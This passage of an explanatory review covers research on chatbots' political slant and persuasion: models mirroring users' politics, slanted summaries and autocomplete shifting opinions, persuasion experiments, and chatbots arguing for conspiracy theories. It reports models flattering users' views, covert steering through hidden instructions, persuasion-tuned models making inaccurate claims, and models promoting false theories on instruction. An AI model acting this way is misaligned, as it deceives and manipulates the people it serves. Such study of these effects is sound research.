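GPT-5.5 adjusted its answers to the user but leaned towards legal abortion overall. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. The averages for models that usually refused are much less certain because they rest on few answers. Timoneda also tested the commercial models through their APIs, so the consumer apps, which have their own system prompts, may behave differently.

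When little was at stake, as with pineapple on pizza, all six models moved towards the user's opinion. On climate change, four gave nearly the same answer to everyone, and Gemma refused more often when the user was sceptical. On a scale where 10 matched the scientific consensus, Grok's average fell from 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing to 6.8 for strong sceptics. All six condemned Nazism even when the user sympathised with it. Developers may therefore be able to limit how much models adjust to users' opinions, though the test can't show whether any particular limit was deliberate.

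In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) used longer arguments to test ChatGPT and Grok. A DeepSeek model played five characters, from a right-wing populist to a left-wing activist, in three tones of voice. The characters argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology. According to the abstract, the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives.

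The effect on factual answers was narrower. At the end of each conversation, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave an explicit no to extreme conservatives about 60% to 70% of the time, and to centrists and liberals more than 85% of the time. The softer answers usually mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT's answers about the main cause of global warming and whether vaccines do more harm than good hardly varied with the user's politics.

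Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound, because the characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. But there is some evidence from ordinary use. Researchers at Penn State and MIT followed 38 people who used a chatbot for two weeks, and found that storing details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to mirror that user's views. A student who has told an assistant about her activism for months may have revealed her politics even if her latest question doesn't mention them.

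### Why a balanced average can mislead

Suppose an assistant's answers on the abortion scale average 8 for liberals and 2 for conservatives. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is 5, the middle of the scale, although neither group receives a middling answer. A paired-prompt test can also miss the problem, because the assistant may write equally good essays for both sides when a tester asks for them and still agree with whichever user it is talking to.

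Such an assistant has no slant towards either side, but it misleads because each user thinks an informed source has independently confirmed what she already believed. If two students with opposite views of a strike ask the same assistant who was to blame, it may tell both that they are broadly right. Each can then cite the assistant against the other, and neither sees the other's answer. Users are likely to become more confident rather than change sides, so this behaviour is of little use to an owner who wants to move everyone in one direction.

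An average can also hide a change between versions. Timoneda compared Grok 4.3 with conversations saved from Grok 3 five months earlier. With each refusal counted as a neutral 5, the averages on abortion were almost the same, at 4.7 and 5.1. But when strong liberals pressed twice and the model took a position, Grok 3's answers averaged 9.2 and Grok 4.3's averaged 3.9. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives. Testers can reveal such changes by reporting refusals separately and giving results for each group of users.

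### What neutral means

Anthropic measures neutrality as equal treatment, using paired prompts to test whether a model responds differently to requests on the same topic from opposing sides. Testers don't need to decide who is right, but some positions don't deserve equally strong support. Gemini, the most balanced model in the Post's test, was the only one to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources.

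Others think a neutral assistant should follow the evidence. The Decoder objects to the Post's simple count of left and right arguments because some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. This objection is strong for questions of fact, but many political questions also depend on values. Economists can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but they can't prove how many lost jobs would be acceptable in return for better pay.

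The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers relied on what users see as fair. This is useful in practice because people are unlikely to trust an assistant they consider partisan. But perceived fairness depends on what users already believe, and a claim that both parties believe can still be false.

These standards can conflict, as with the question about illegal immigrants voting in 2020. Equal treatment would require arguing for yes and no with similar length and care, while following the evidence would require a plain no. The answer both parties would rate as fairest is probably a no that first acknowledges concerns about election security, much like the softer wording ChatGPT gave conservatives more often. Some Republicans might consider the plain no partisan, while many Democrats would object to giving the two claims equal space.

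The plain no is the best answer here because the question is factual, though a sentence about why people worry would do no harm if every user received it. Equal treatment better suits a question such as whether to abolish the electoral college, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the policy. Ceren Budak, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that neutrality is only one of the values that matter, and is more concerned about answers that harm vulnerable people.

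Many homework questions mix facts and values. If a student asks whether immigration lowers wages and whether the government should reduce immigration, a good answer would report the research on wages and set out the arguments about policy. A tester should score the two parts separately, because a single score for balance could penalise the assistant for getting the facts right.

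## What slanted summaries and writing help do to users' opinions

A slant in an assistant's answers matters to a student only if it changes what she thinks or writes, which an audit can't measure. Several experiments have tested for such changes by having people read a summary, write with suggestions or question a chatbot, and then asking for their opinions. In most of them, people's opinions moved towards the assistant's side, usually by a small or moderate amount.

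### Summaries of a strike and a student protest

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to an ordinary history assignment. The researchers asked a roughly representative sample of 1,912 American adults to read short accounts of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 campaign by student groups called the Third World Liberation Front, which led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments. The researchers chose these events because few Americans know much about them. Karell says in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that a summary of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, since many people already hold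 strong views about them.

The researchers randomly assigned each reader to one of four versions. One was Wikipedia's text, lightly edited for length. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the other three. For the default summaries, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher but gave it no political instructions. For the liberal and conservative summaries, they first gave it survey answers typical of liberals or conservatives, respectively. All the summaries were factually accurate, so the slant came from their emphasis and tone.

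Readers then answered questions about related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, converted to a 0–100 scale | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
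| Default GPT-4o | 3.57 | 2.5 points more liberal | 0.14 |
| Liberal GPT-4o | 3.67 | 5 points more liberal | 0.28 |
| Conservative GPT-4o | 3.36 | 3 points more conservative | 0.13 |

The default result matters most for everyday use because few students ask for a political slant. The model's default summaries had about half the effect of those it was asked to make liberal. GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events in a liberal way, even without the instruction to act as a historian.

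The result for the default summaries is also the least certain. They had no statistically significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analysed each group separately. The smaller samples may explain this, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The liberal summaries shifted opinions in all three groups by similar amounts. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives, perhaps because other readers resisted them, or because the instruction conflicted with the model's own leaning and weakened the text.

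The results also depend on the choice of Wikipedia as the comparison, which isn't a perfectly neutral source. The study compared groups after reading instead of tracking how each person's opinion changed, so it measured a difference between the readers of two sources. If Wikipedia's account of the strike leans slightly towards the employers, a fair summary would look liberal beside it. Readers gave their opinions straight after each text, so nobody knows whether the difference lasted until the next day. The main paper doesn't report whether readers noticed a slant.

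In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked what appear to be the same readers three factual questions about each event. Those who had read the default AI summaries scored 0.48 SD higher than those who had read Wikipedia. Readers of the slanted summaries also did better than Wikipedia readers, and knowing that AI had written the text made no significant difference. The AI versions may have helped because they had shorter sentences and were easier to read. Doing well on a quiz after reading a summary is therefore not evidence that the summary was fair.

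### A one-sided summary above the search results

On a search page, readers can compare an AI summary with the search results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults mock search pages about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Every page had the same mix of 12 results for its topic: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from those results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

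The summary contained only information from the results below it, but it still moved attitudes towards its side by almost 0.4 points on a six-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with a page that had no summary. That equals nearly 8 points on a 0–100 scale, which is more than in the Yale study. However, the questions were more direct. Xu and colleagues asked people who had read about raw milk what they thought of drinking it, whereas the Yale readers had to generalize from a 1919 strike to strikes as a whole.

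Summaries about harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing a summary at the top of the page instead of in the middle increased its effect on attitudes, mainly for summaries about harms. Summaries about benefits influenced people more if they knew little about the topic. In several comparisons, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade.

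Participants trusted the summaries about equally, whichever side the summaries favored. But they couldn't click on any of the results, and half of them finished the study in under five minutes. Someone writing an essay might open a few pages and find the side the summary left out. Still, plenty of people read only the summary, and the experiment is fairly realistic for them.

### Suggestions that appear while people write

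Writing with an assistant involves more than reading, because the student has to put an opinion into words. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

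Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay about standardised testing. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could insert them by pressing tab. Afterwards, the people with suggestions favoured testing more than those who had written alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. That is up to 12 points on a 0–100 scale, several times the effect of the default summaries in the Yale study.

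There are two broad explanations for why slanted writing help changes users' opinions. Suppose a writer mildly opposes standardised tests, and the assistant suggests that tests give talented pupils from poor schools a chance to stand out. She may not have thought of that argument and may find it convincing. Or the argument may have little effect on her, and she may come to believe what the essay says because she wrote it.

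To separate these explanations, the researchers gave a third group the assistant's arguments as a list before they started writing. If new arguments were the whole explanation, the list should have worked as well as the suggestions. The list had a weaker effect, so writing with the assistant seems to add something. But people can skim a list, while a suggestion appears where the writer is looking, so some of the extra effect may come from writers paying more attention to the suggestions.

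About 30% of the people who were shown suggestions accepted none of the suggested words, yet their attitudes also shifted. This counts against the simplest version of the second explanation, in which people insert the assistant's sentences and then adopt them as their own opinion. These people could still have put the suggested ideas into their own words.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism, and named three possibilities. Writers may adjust their stated opinion to match their essay because a mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from the essay, much as another reader would (self-perception). Or the suggested side may be easier to recall when the survey starts (biased scanning). In the last case, the effect might fade once the writer thinks about other arguments again, but the researchers didn't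 follow anyone long enough to find out.

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions with a biased assistant, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The suggestions usually appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before people had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then put much of their effort into judging the suggested ideas and building on them. Topics raised in suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had inserted directly. Part of this link may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed. The writers felt fully in control because they could always delete a sentence.

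### Why warnings did not help the writers

In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made liberal suggestions on some topics and conservative ones on others. The researchers had asked for everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's opinion shifted. People who saw suggestions shifted towards the position the suggestions supported, while the control group didn't shift.

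Most people who saw the suggestions described the assistant as reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift in their opinions.

The failure of the debriefing is the more troubling of the two because it suggests that a student who later learns her assistant was slanted may keep the opinion it gave her. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warnings can help when chatbots try to change people's minds in conversation. Williams-Ceci suspects that writers may need a warning beside each biased suggestion, as they decide what to do with it.

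Disclaimers also failed in a study of a different problem, the impression that AI-assisted writing gives of its author. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

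Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI judged the writers of the AI-assisted ones to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 0–100 scales. Most writers had said they wouldn't want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, pop-up messages about such distortions did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred the AI version.

Röttger and colleagues measured how the writers came across, not whether their opinions changed. But if people come to believe what they have written, approving a more extreme paragraph could make them more extreme too. This might happen to a student even if the assistant favors neither side.

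### Chatbots that answer questions and comment on a budget

Students also ask assistants questions and seek feedback on their work. Fisher, Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington tested both uses with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). Hidden instructions made GPT-3.5's answers liberal, conservative or neutral, and participants knew only that they would be using an AI language model. They had to send at least three messages per task and sent about five on average.

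In one task, people gave their opinion on two little-known subjects, asked the chatbot about them, and gave their opinion again. The subjects included covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage, and the Lacey Act of 1900, which bans trade in illegally taken wildlife. Most people treated the chatbot like a search engine. In about 81% of first messages, people asked what the subject was, and only about 6% of people wanted the chatbot's opinion.

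On subjects that conservatives usually support, the liberal chatbot reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans. The conservative chatbot increased support among Democrats but not significantly among Republicans, who may already have agreed with it. On subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties, while the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral chatbot had also moved people in a liberal direction, which left less room for a difference between the two.

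Fisher and colleagues report these effects as regression coefficients, which are hard to compare with the scale points in other studies. Where the slant had a significant effect, it multiplied the odds of a larger shift towards the chatbot's side by roughly two to four. Each chatbot was tested on about 50 people from each party, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger.

In the other task, each participant acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. They submitted a budget, got the chatbot's comments, discussed them and submitted a final version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot leaned against their party.

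| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The clearest changes relative to the neutral chatbot were in education and veterans' services for the Democrats, and in public safety and education for the Republicans. Almost half of the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, which makes this task closer to taking advice than to reading a slanted summary, although nobody had told them which way the chatbot leaned. A student who asks an assistant to improve her draft is in a similar position.

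The researchers then used GPT-4 to label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations. All three chatbots, including the neutral one, used similar techniques, such as appeals to values, appeals to authority and repetition, but they differed in framing. The conservative chatbot wrote about "the safety of our citizens" and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about a more equitable society and vulnerable residents. A tester who searches for manipulative tricks could miss this slant, because it came from which considerations the chatbot raised.

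Of the people who used a slanted chatbot, 54% recognised its bias, far more than the writing experiments would suggest. Bias may be easier to notice in a chatbot that argues for veterans' funding over several replies than in a stream of short suggestions. But people who recognised the bias changed their opinions about as much as those who didn't. This comparison is weak because the groups were small and the researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed the bias.

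The same problem applies to the more hopeful finding, that people who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected. This result was statistically significant for Democrats on the conservative subjects. In the budget task, the differences were only borderline, and only for one service in each party. People who know about AI may also be more educated or more interested in politics, so the study can't show that lessons about AI would protect anyone. The finding doesn't contradict the failure of the warning in the writing experiment, because it concerns general knowledge of AI, while the warning was about one particular tool.

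### Whether people learn as much as from a search engine

Students who don't use an assistant have to get their information elsewhere, usually from a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared the two in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In their first trial, 1,147 people in Britain rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Participants then researched two of the four topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model).

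Chatbot users and search users both ended up believing more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by nearly identical amounts. The chatbot group took about 18 minutes and the search group about 20. Research also made both groups slightly more progressive, by equal amounts. Without the search group, it would have been easy to blame that shift on the chatbots.

In a second trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to persuade users or to support whatever they already believed. Neither instruction made a measurable difference compared with ordinary GPT-4o, which seems to conflict with the results from Fisher's team. One possible reason is that the persuasive version argued for a side the researchers picked at random, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the averages. Luettgau and colleagues also note that they tested no model known for a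 strong political bias, so their results may understate what such a model could do.

Two more experiments suggest that assistants can help people learn. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey gave Americans ChatGPT, Google or no help in learning about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but on most measures their results were similar to those of Google users. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot that used California's official voter guide, and tested it in the weeks around the November 2024 election. Voters with BallotBot answered in-depth questions about the ballot measures better than voters with an ordinary digital guide, and were less overconfident. The official guide probably helped by giving the chatbot a reliable source for the questions people were likely to ask.

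The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots' effect on politics and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That is reasonable if the fear is that chatbots make people believe false claims, but it is less reassuring about slant, because people can learn true facts and still move towards one side, as readers of the liberal summaries did in the Yale study. It is also unclear how long the knowledge lasts. A Carnegie Endowment overview (2026) mentions research suggesting that people who learn from AI summaries may gain shallower knowledge, which a quiz right after reading might not reveal.

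### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all these experiments measured opinions in the same sitting. Karell thinks small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, but the Yale study didn't test this. The effects might also fade between uses, or cancel out if a student gets her next summary from a different source. The one long test of hidden persuasion found a very small effect, which is a reason not to multiply the result of a single session by the number of times someone opens an assistant.

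The researchers also chose obscure events and laws because people have few fixed opinions about them, so the effects would probably be smaller for abortion or a presidential candidate. This matters less for homework than for elections, since teachers often set subjects that pupils know little about. The researchers built in the slant themselves, except in the default summaries and the unprompted chatbots in the learning trials, and this built-in slant may have been stronger than any in a popular assistant. The studies used older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which write less well than current assistants. But current assistants may be more balanced, so it is hard to guess which way the results would change.

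Most participants were adults from online panels who weren't being graded. The closest experiment with students is about gender stereotypes. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 undergraduates in Bangladesh to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The male and female versions of the graduate had the same biography except for the name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some with a neutral version of the open-weight model Llama 3.3, and some with a version whose system prompt steered men and women towards stereotypical jobs.

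Thirty of the 42 students who used the biased assistant recommended a job that matched the stereotype, compared with 16 of 41 who used the neutral assistant and 18 of 40 who worked without AI. The biased assistant also changed how students described women. About 48% of the sentences in that group's essays presented the woman as independent, ambitious or successful, compared with roughly 64% in the other two groups. Descriptions of men barely changed. None of the students who used the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions.

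This is good evidence that one hidden instruction can affect students' work without their noticing, at least when they have to use the assistant. Hossain and colleagues didn't measure whether the students' own beliefs about men and women changed, and someone who wants to finish an assignment may accept a suggestion without agreeing with it. The stereotype was also about careers, so the result may not apply to political views, such as those on taxes or immigration.

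None of these experiments tested schoolchildren, and published ones that measure schoolchildren's political opinions are hard to find. Results from adults could understate or overstate the effect on pupils. A 14-year-old probably knows less about most political subjects, and some of the adults who knew less were easier to persuade. She may also have fewer opinions to defend. But a pupil who copies a summary for class may barely read it, and a teacher or classmate may then contradict it, whereas adults who took part alone online had nobody to argue with.

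## Why chatbots that argue openly are persuasive

In the experiments on summaries and writing help, people wanted a task done and received slanted help. In experiments on overt persuasion, researchers instead tell a chatbot to change someone's mind about a single question. This generally shifts opinions more than slanted summaries do.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (Science, December 2025), reports the largest test. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. Participants had to complete at least two exchanges and could continue for up to ten. They averaged seven, which took about nine minutes. The researchers compared their later ratings with those of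 a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Commercial models moved people by roughly ten points. Part of this effect came from conversation itself. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about nine. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers then varied the model, its instructions and its training to find out which changes added most.

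| Change | Extra effect in scale points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Information about the user, such as age, party and initial opinion | 0.4 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, instead of just "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, in open-weight Llama models | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, in commercial models | 0.6 |
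| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different post-training by OpenAI | 3.5 |

Larger models were reliably more persuasive only when the researchers gave every model the same post-training. Among commercial models, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), both thought to be much larger.

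Personalisation added the least, although it has worried people since Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, claimed to have targeted individual voters in 2016. Smaller experiments had already cast doubt on its effect. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader and untailored ones. If the same arguments work on most people, a chatbot gains little from knowing who the user is.

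Post-training could increase persuasiveness by up to 51%, compared with 27% for the best prompt. The researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

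Hackenburg and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that selecting replies in this way raised the effect of a small Llama model from about six points to nine. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A Llama model of that size can run on a good laptop, so a campaign or a foreign government wouldn't need access to the largest models or permission from the companies that own them.

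An operator who combined the most effective model, prompt and training could move people by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. Someone who moved from 20 to 46 would still disagree.

### Elections in three countries

Voters usually have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about policy details, so elections are a harder test of persuasion. Hause Lin and colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and published them in Nature in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful and factual, and that participants knew it would try to persuade them.

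| Vote | Participants | Shift among people who started on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| United States, chatbot for Kamala Harris | 2,306 across both US chatbots | 3.9 points |
| United States, chatbot for Donald Trump | | 1.5 or 2.3 points |
| Canada | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | About 10 points |
| Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics | About 500 | Roughly 10 to 14 points on average, among all participants |

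The two figures for the Trump chatbot come from different accounts of the study. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University article (Waldron, 2026), gives 1.51 points, while Polskie Radio attributes a figure of 2.3 points to Czarnek, one of the researchers. With either figure, the American effects were much smaller than the Canadian and Polish ones, but still large for politics. The shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of video advertisements that researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

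Familiarity may explain much of the difference. By the autumn of 2024, most Americans already knew a lot about Trump, whereas a ballot measure on psychedelics was new to most voters. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, which fits this explanation. Advertisements also do better on policies than on candidates. According to Smithsonian magazine, a professional video on a policy issue typically has an effect of about 4.5 points, so the Massachusetts chatbots were two or three times as effective as advertising, not four.

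The chatbots had more effect when they discussed a candidate's policies than when they discussed personality. They only slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported the chatbot's candidate. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), about a third of the effect remained a month later. The researchers measured what people thought of the candidates and how they intended to vote, not how they voted.

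Lin and colleagues also barred some of the chatbots from using facts. Those chatbots could still be polite, appeal to values and answer objections, but they became far less persuasive.

### Many claims, delivered quickly

The leading explanation for chatbots' persuasiveness is that they supply a lot of information quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by counting checkable claims, which include "the strike cost the city two million pounds a day" but not "workers deserve respect".

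Of the eight instructions given to the models, the one to supply facts and evidence worked best. Some techniques that psychologists have recommended did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal experience. When told to supply facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions.

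Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

This is suggestive, but an instruction that leads a chatbot to make more claims may also make its replies longer, more confident or better organised, and any of these could be what persuades people. Many of the same researchers next ran a stronger test, in which they took one chatbot and restricted how much it could write.

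### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy proposals, and the researchers measured effects against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

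| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent two four-hour sessions using a tool that showed how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they used more facts and were about one point more persuasive,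 but that improvement could easily be due to chance.

The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers then added a condition in which the AI had to write replies of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

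The limits cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The changes in participants' ratings fit the information explanation. Scores for the strength of the arguments and for how much participants had learned fell by almost 12 points each, while scores for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by six or seven. If the unrestricted AI had persuaded people mainly through warmth, the scores for feeling understood and enjoyment should have fallen more than the other two.

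This is the best evidence for the mechanism because participants were randomly assigned to the restricted AI. But the researchers limited speed and length together, so we can't tell whether a fast chatbot with short replies, or a slow one with long replies, would keep its advantage. Conversations with the restricted AI also averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so the AI probably wrote more in total. The debaters may have been slightly more persuasive per message.

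The conditions may also have held the humans back because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for an answer, as a campaign's staff would. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that everyone in the study was talking to a stranger, and that people might resist a chatbot's thirty-seven claims more easily than one text from a friend.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years each tried to persuade people to donate to the charity. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give away any part of it. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. Participants gave real money, but they could give at most £1, so the result may not carry over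 to a monthly donation or a vote.

### What the extra claims cost in accuracy

A chatbot that needs 25 claims to support its side of an argument may not find 25 true ones. For the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web access to check 466,769 claims and score each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample of claims, the model's scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

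Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. With the combination of methods the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

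David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 papers, told Scientific American that a chatbot that runs out of good evidence starts "grasping at straws and making up claims". On this account, the false claims are a by-product of pushing the chatbot to make more claims. One result supports this explanation: when the researchers explicitly told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, but it did not become more persuasive.

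Falsehoods didn't seem to put the chatbots at a disadvantage either. In the comparison with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether participants felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate and accurate claims were equally associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot. A user can't look up 37 claims mid-conversation, so the accuracy of what she reads depends on the people who trained and instructed the model.

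In the election experiments, most claims were accurate, but chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones in all three countries, despite instructions to be factual. Waldron reports that politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference, which suggests that it was not caused by a left-wing slant in the AI fact-checker. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion may exploit imbalances in the information models have learned from. If the training text contains fewer well-documented arguments for one side, a model that has to produce many claims for that side will run out of true ones sooner.

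### Chatbots that promote conspiracy theories

Most policy questions have respectable arguments on both sides, so they don't show how well a chatbot can argue for something that is probably false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. By the researchers' check, about nine in ten of these theories were false. Participants could see which side the chatbot took, but learned only afterwards that it might have deceived them, so these conversations were both overt and manipulative.

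| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

With one exception in the table, models raised belief in the theories about as readily as they lowered it. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards did little to stop GPT-4o from arguing for the theories, which it did in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to. People who heard GPT-4o argue for a theory rated its arguments as stronger, and the model as less adversarial, than did people who heard it argue against one. This may be because GPT-4o supported a suspicion the first group already had.

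The exception is the version that the researchers told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by more than half, while its power to debunk them stayed about the same. This was partly because it failed to argue for the theory at all in 15% of the conversations. Often it began laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. In those conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

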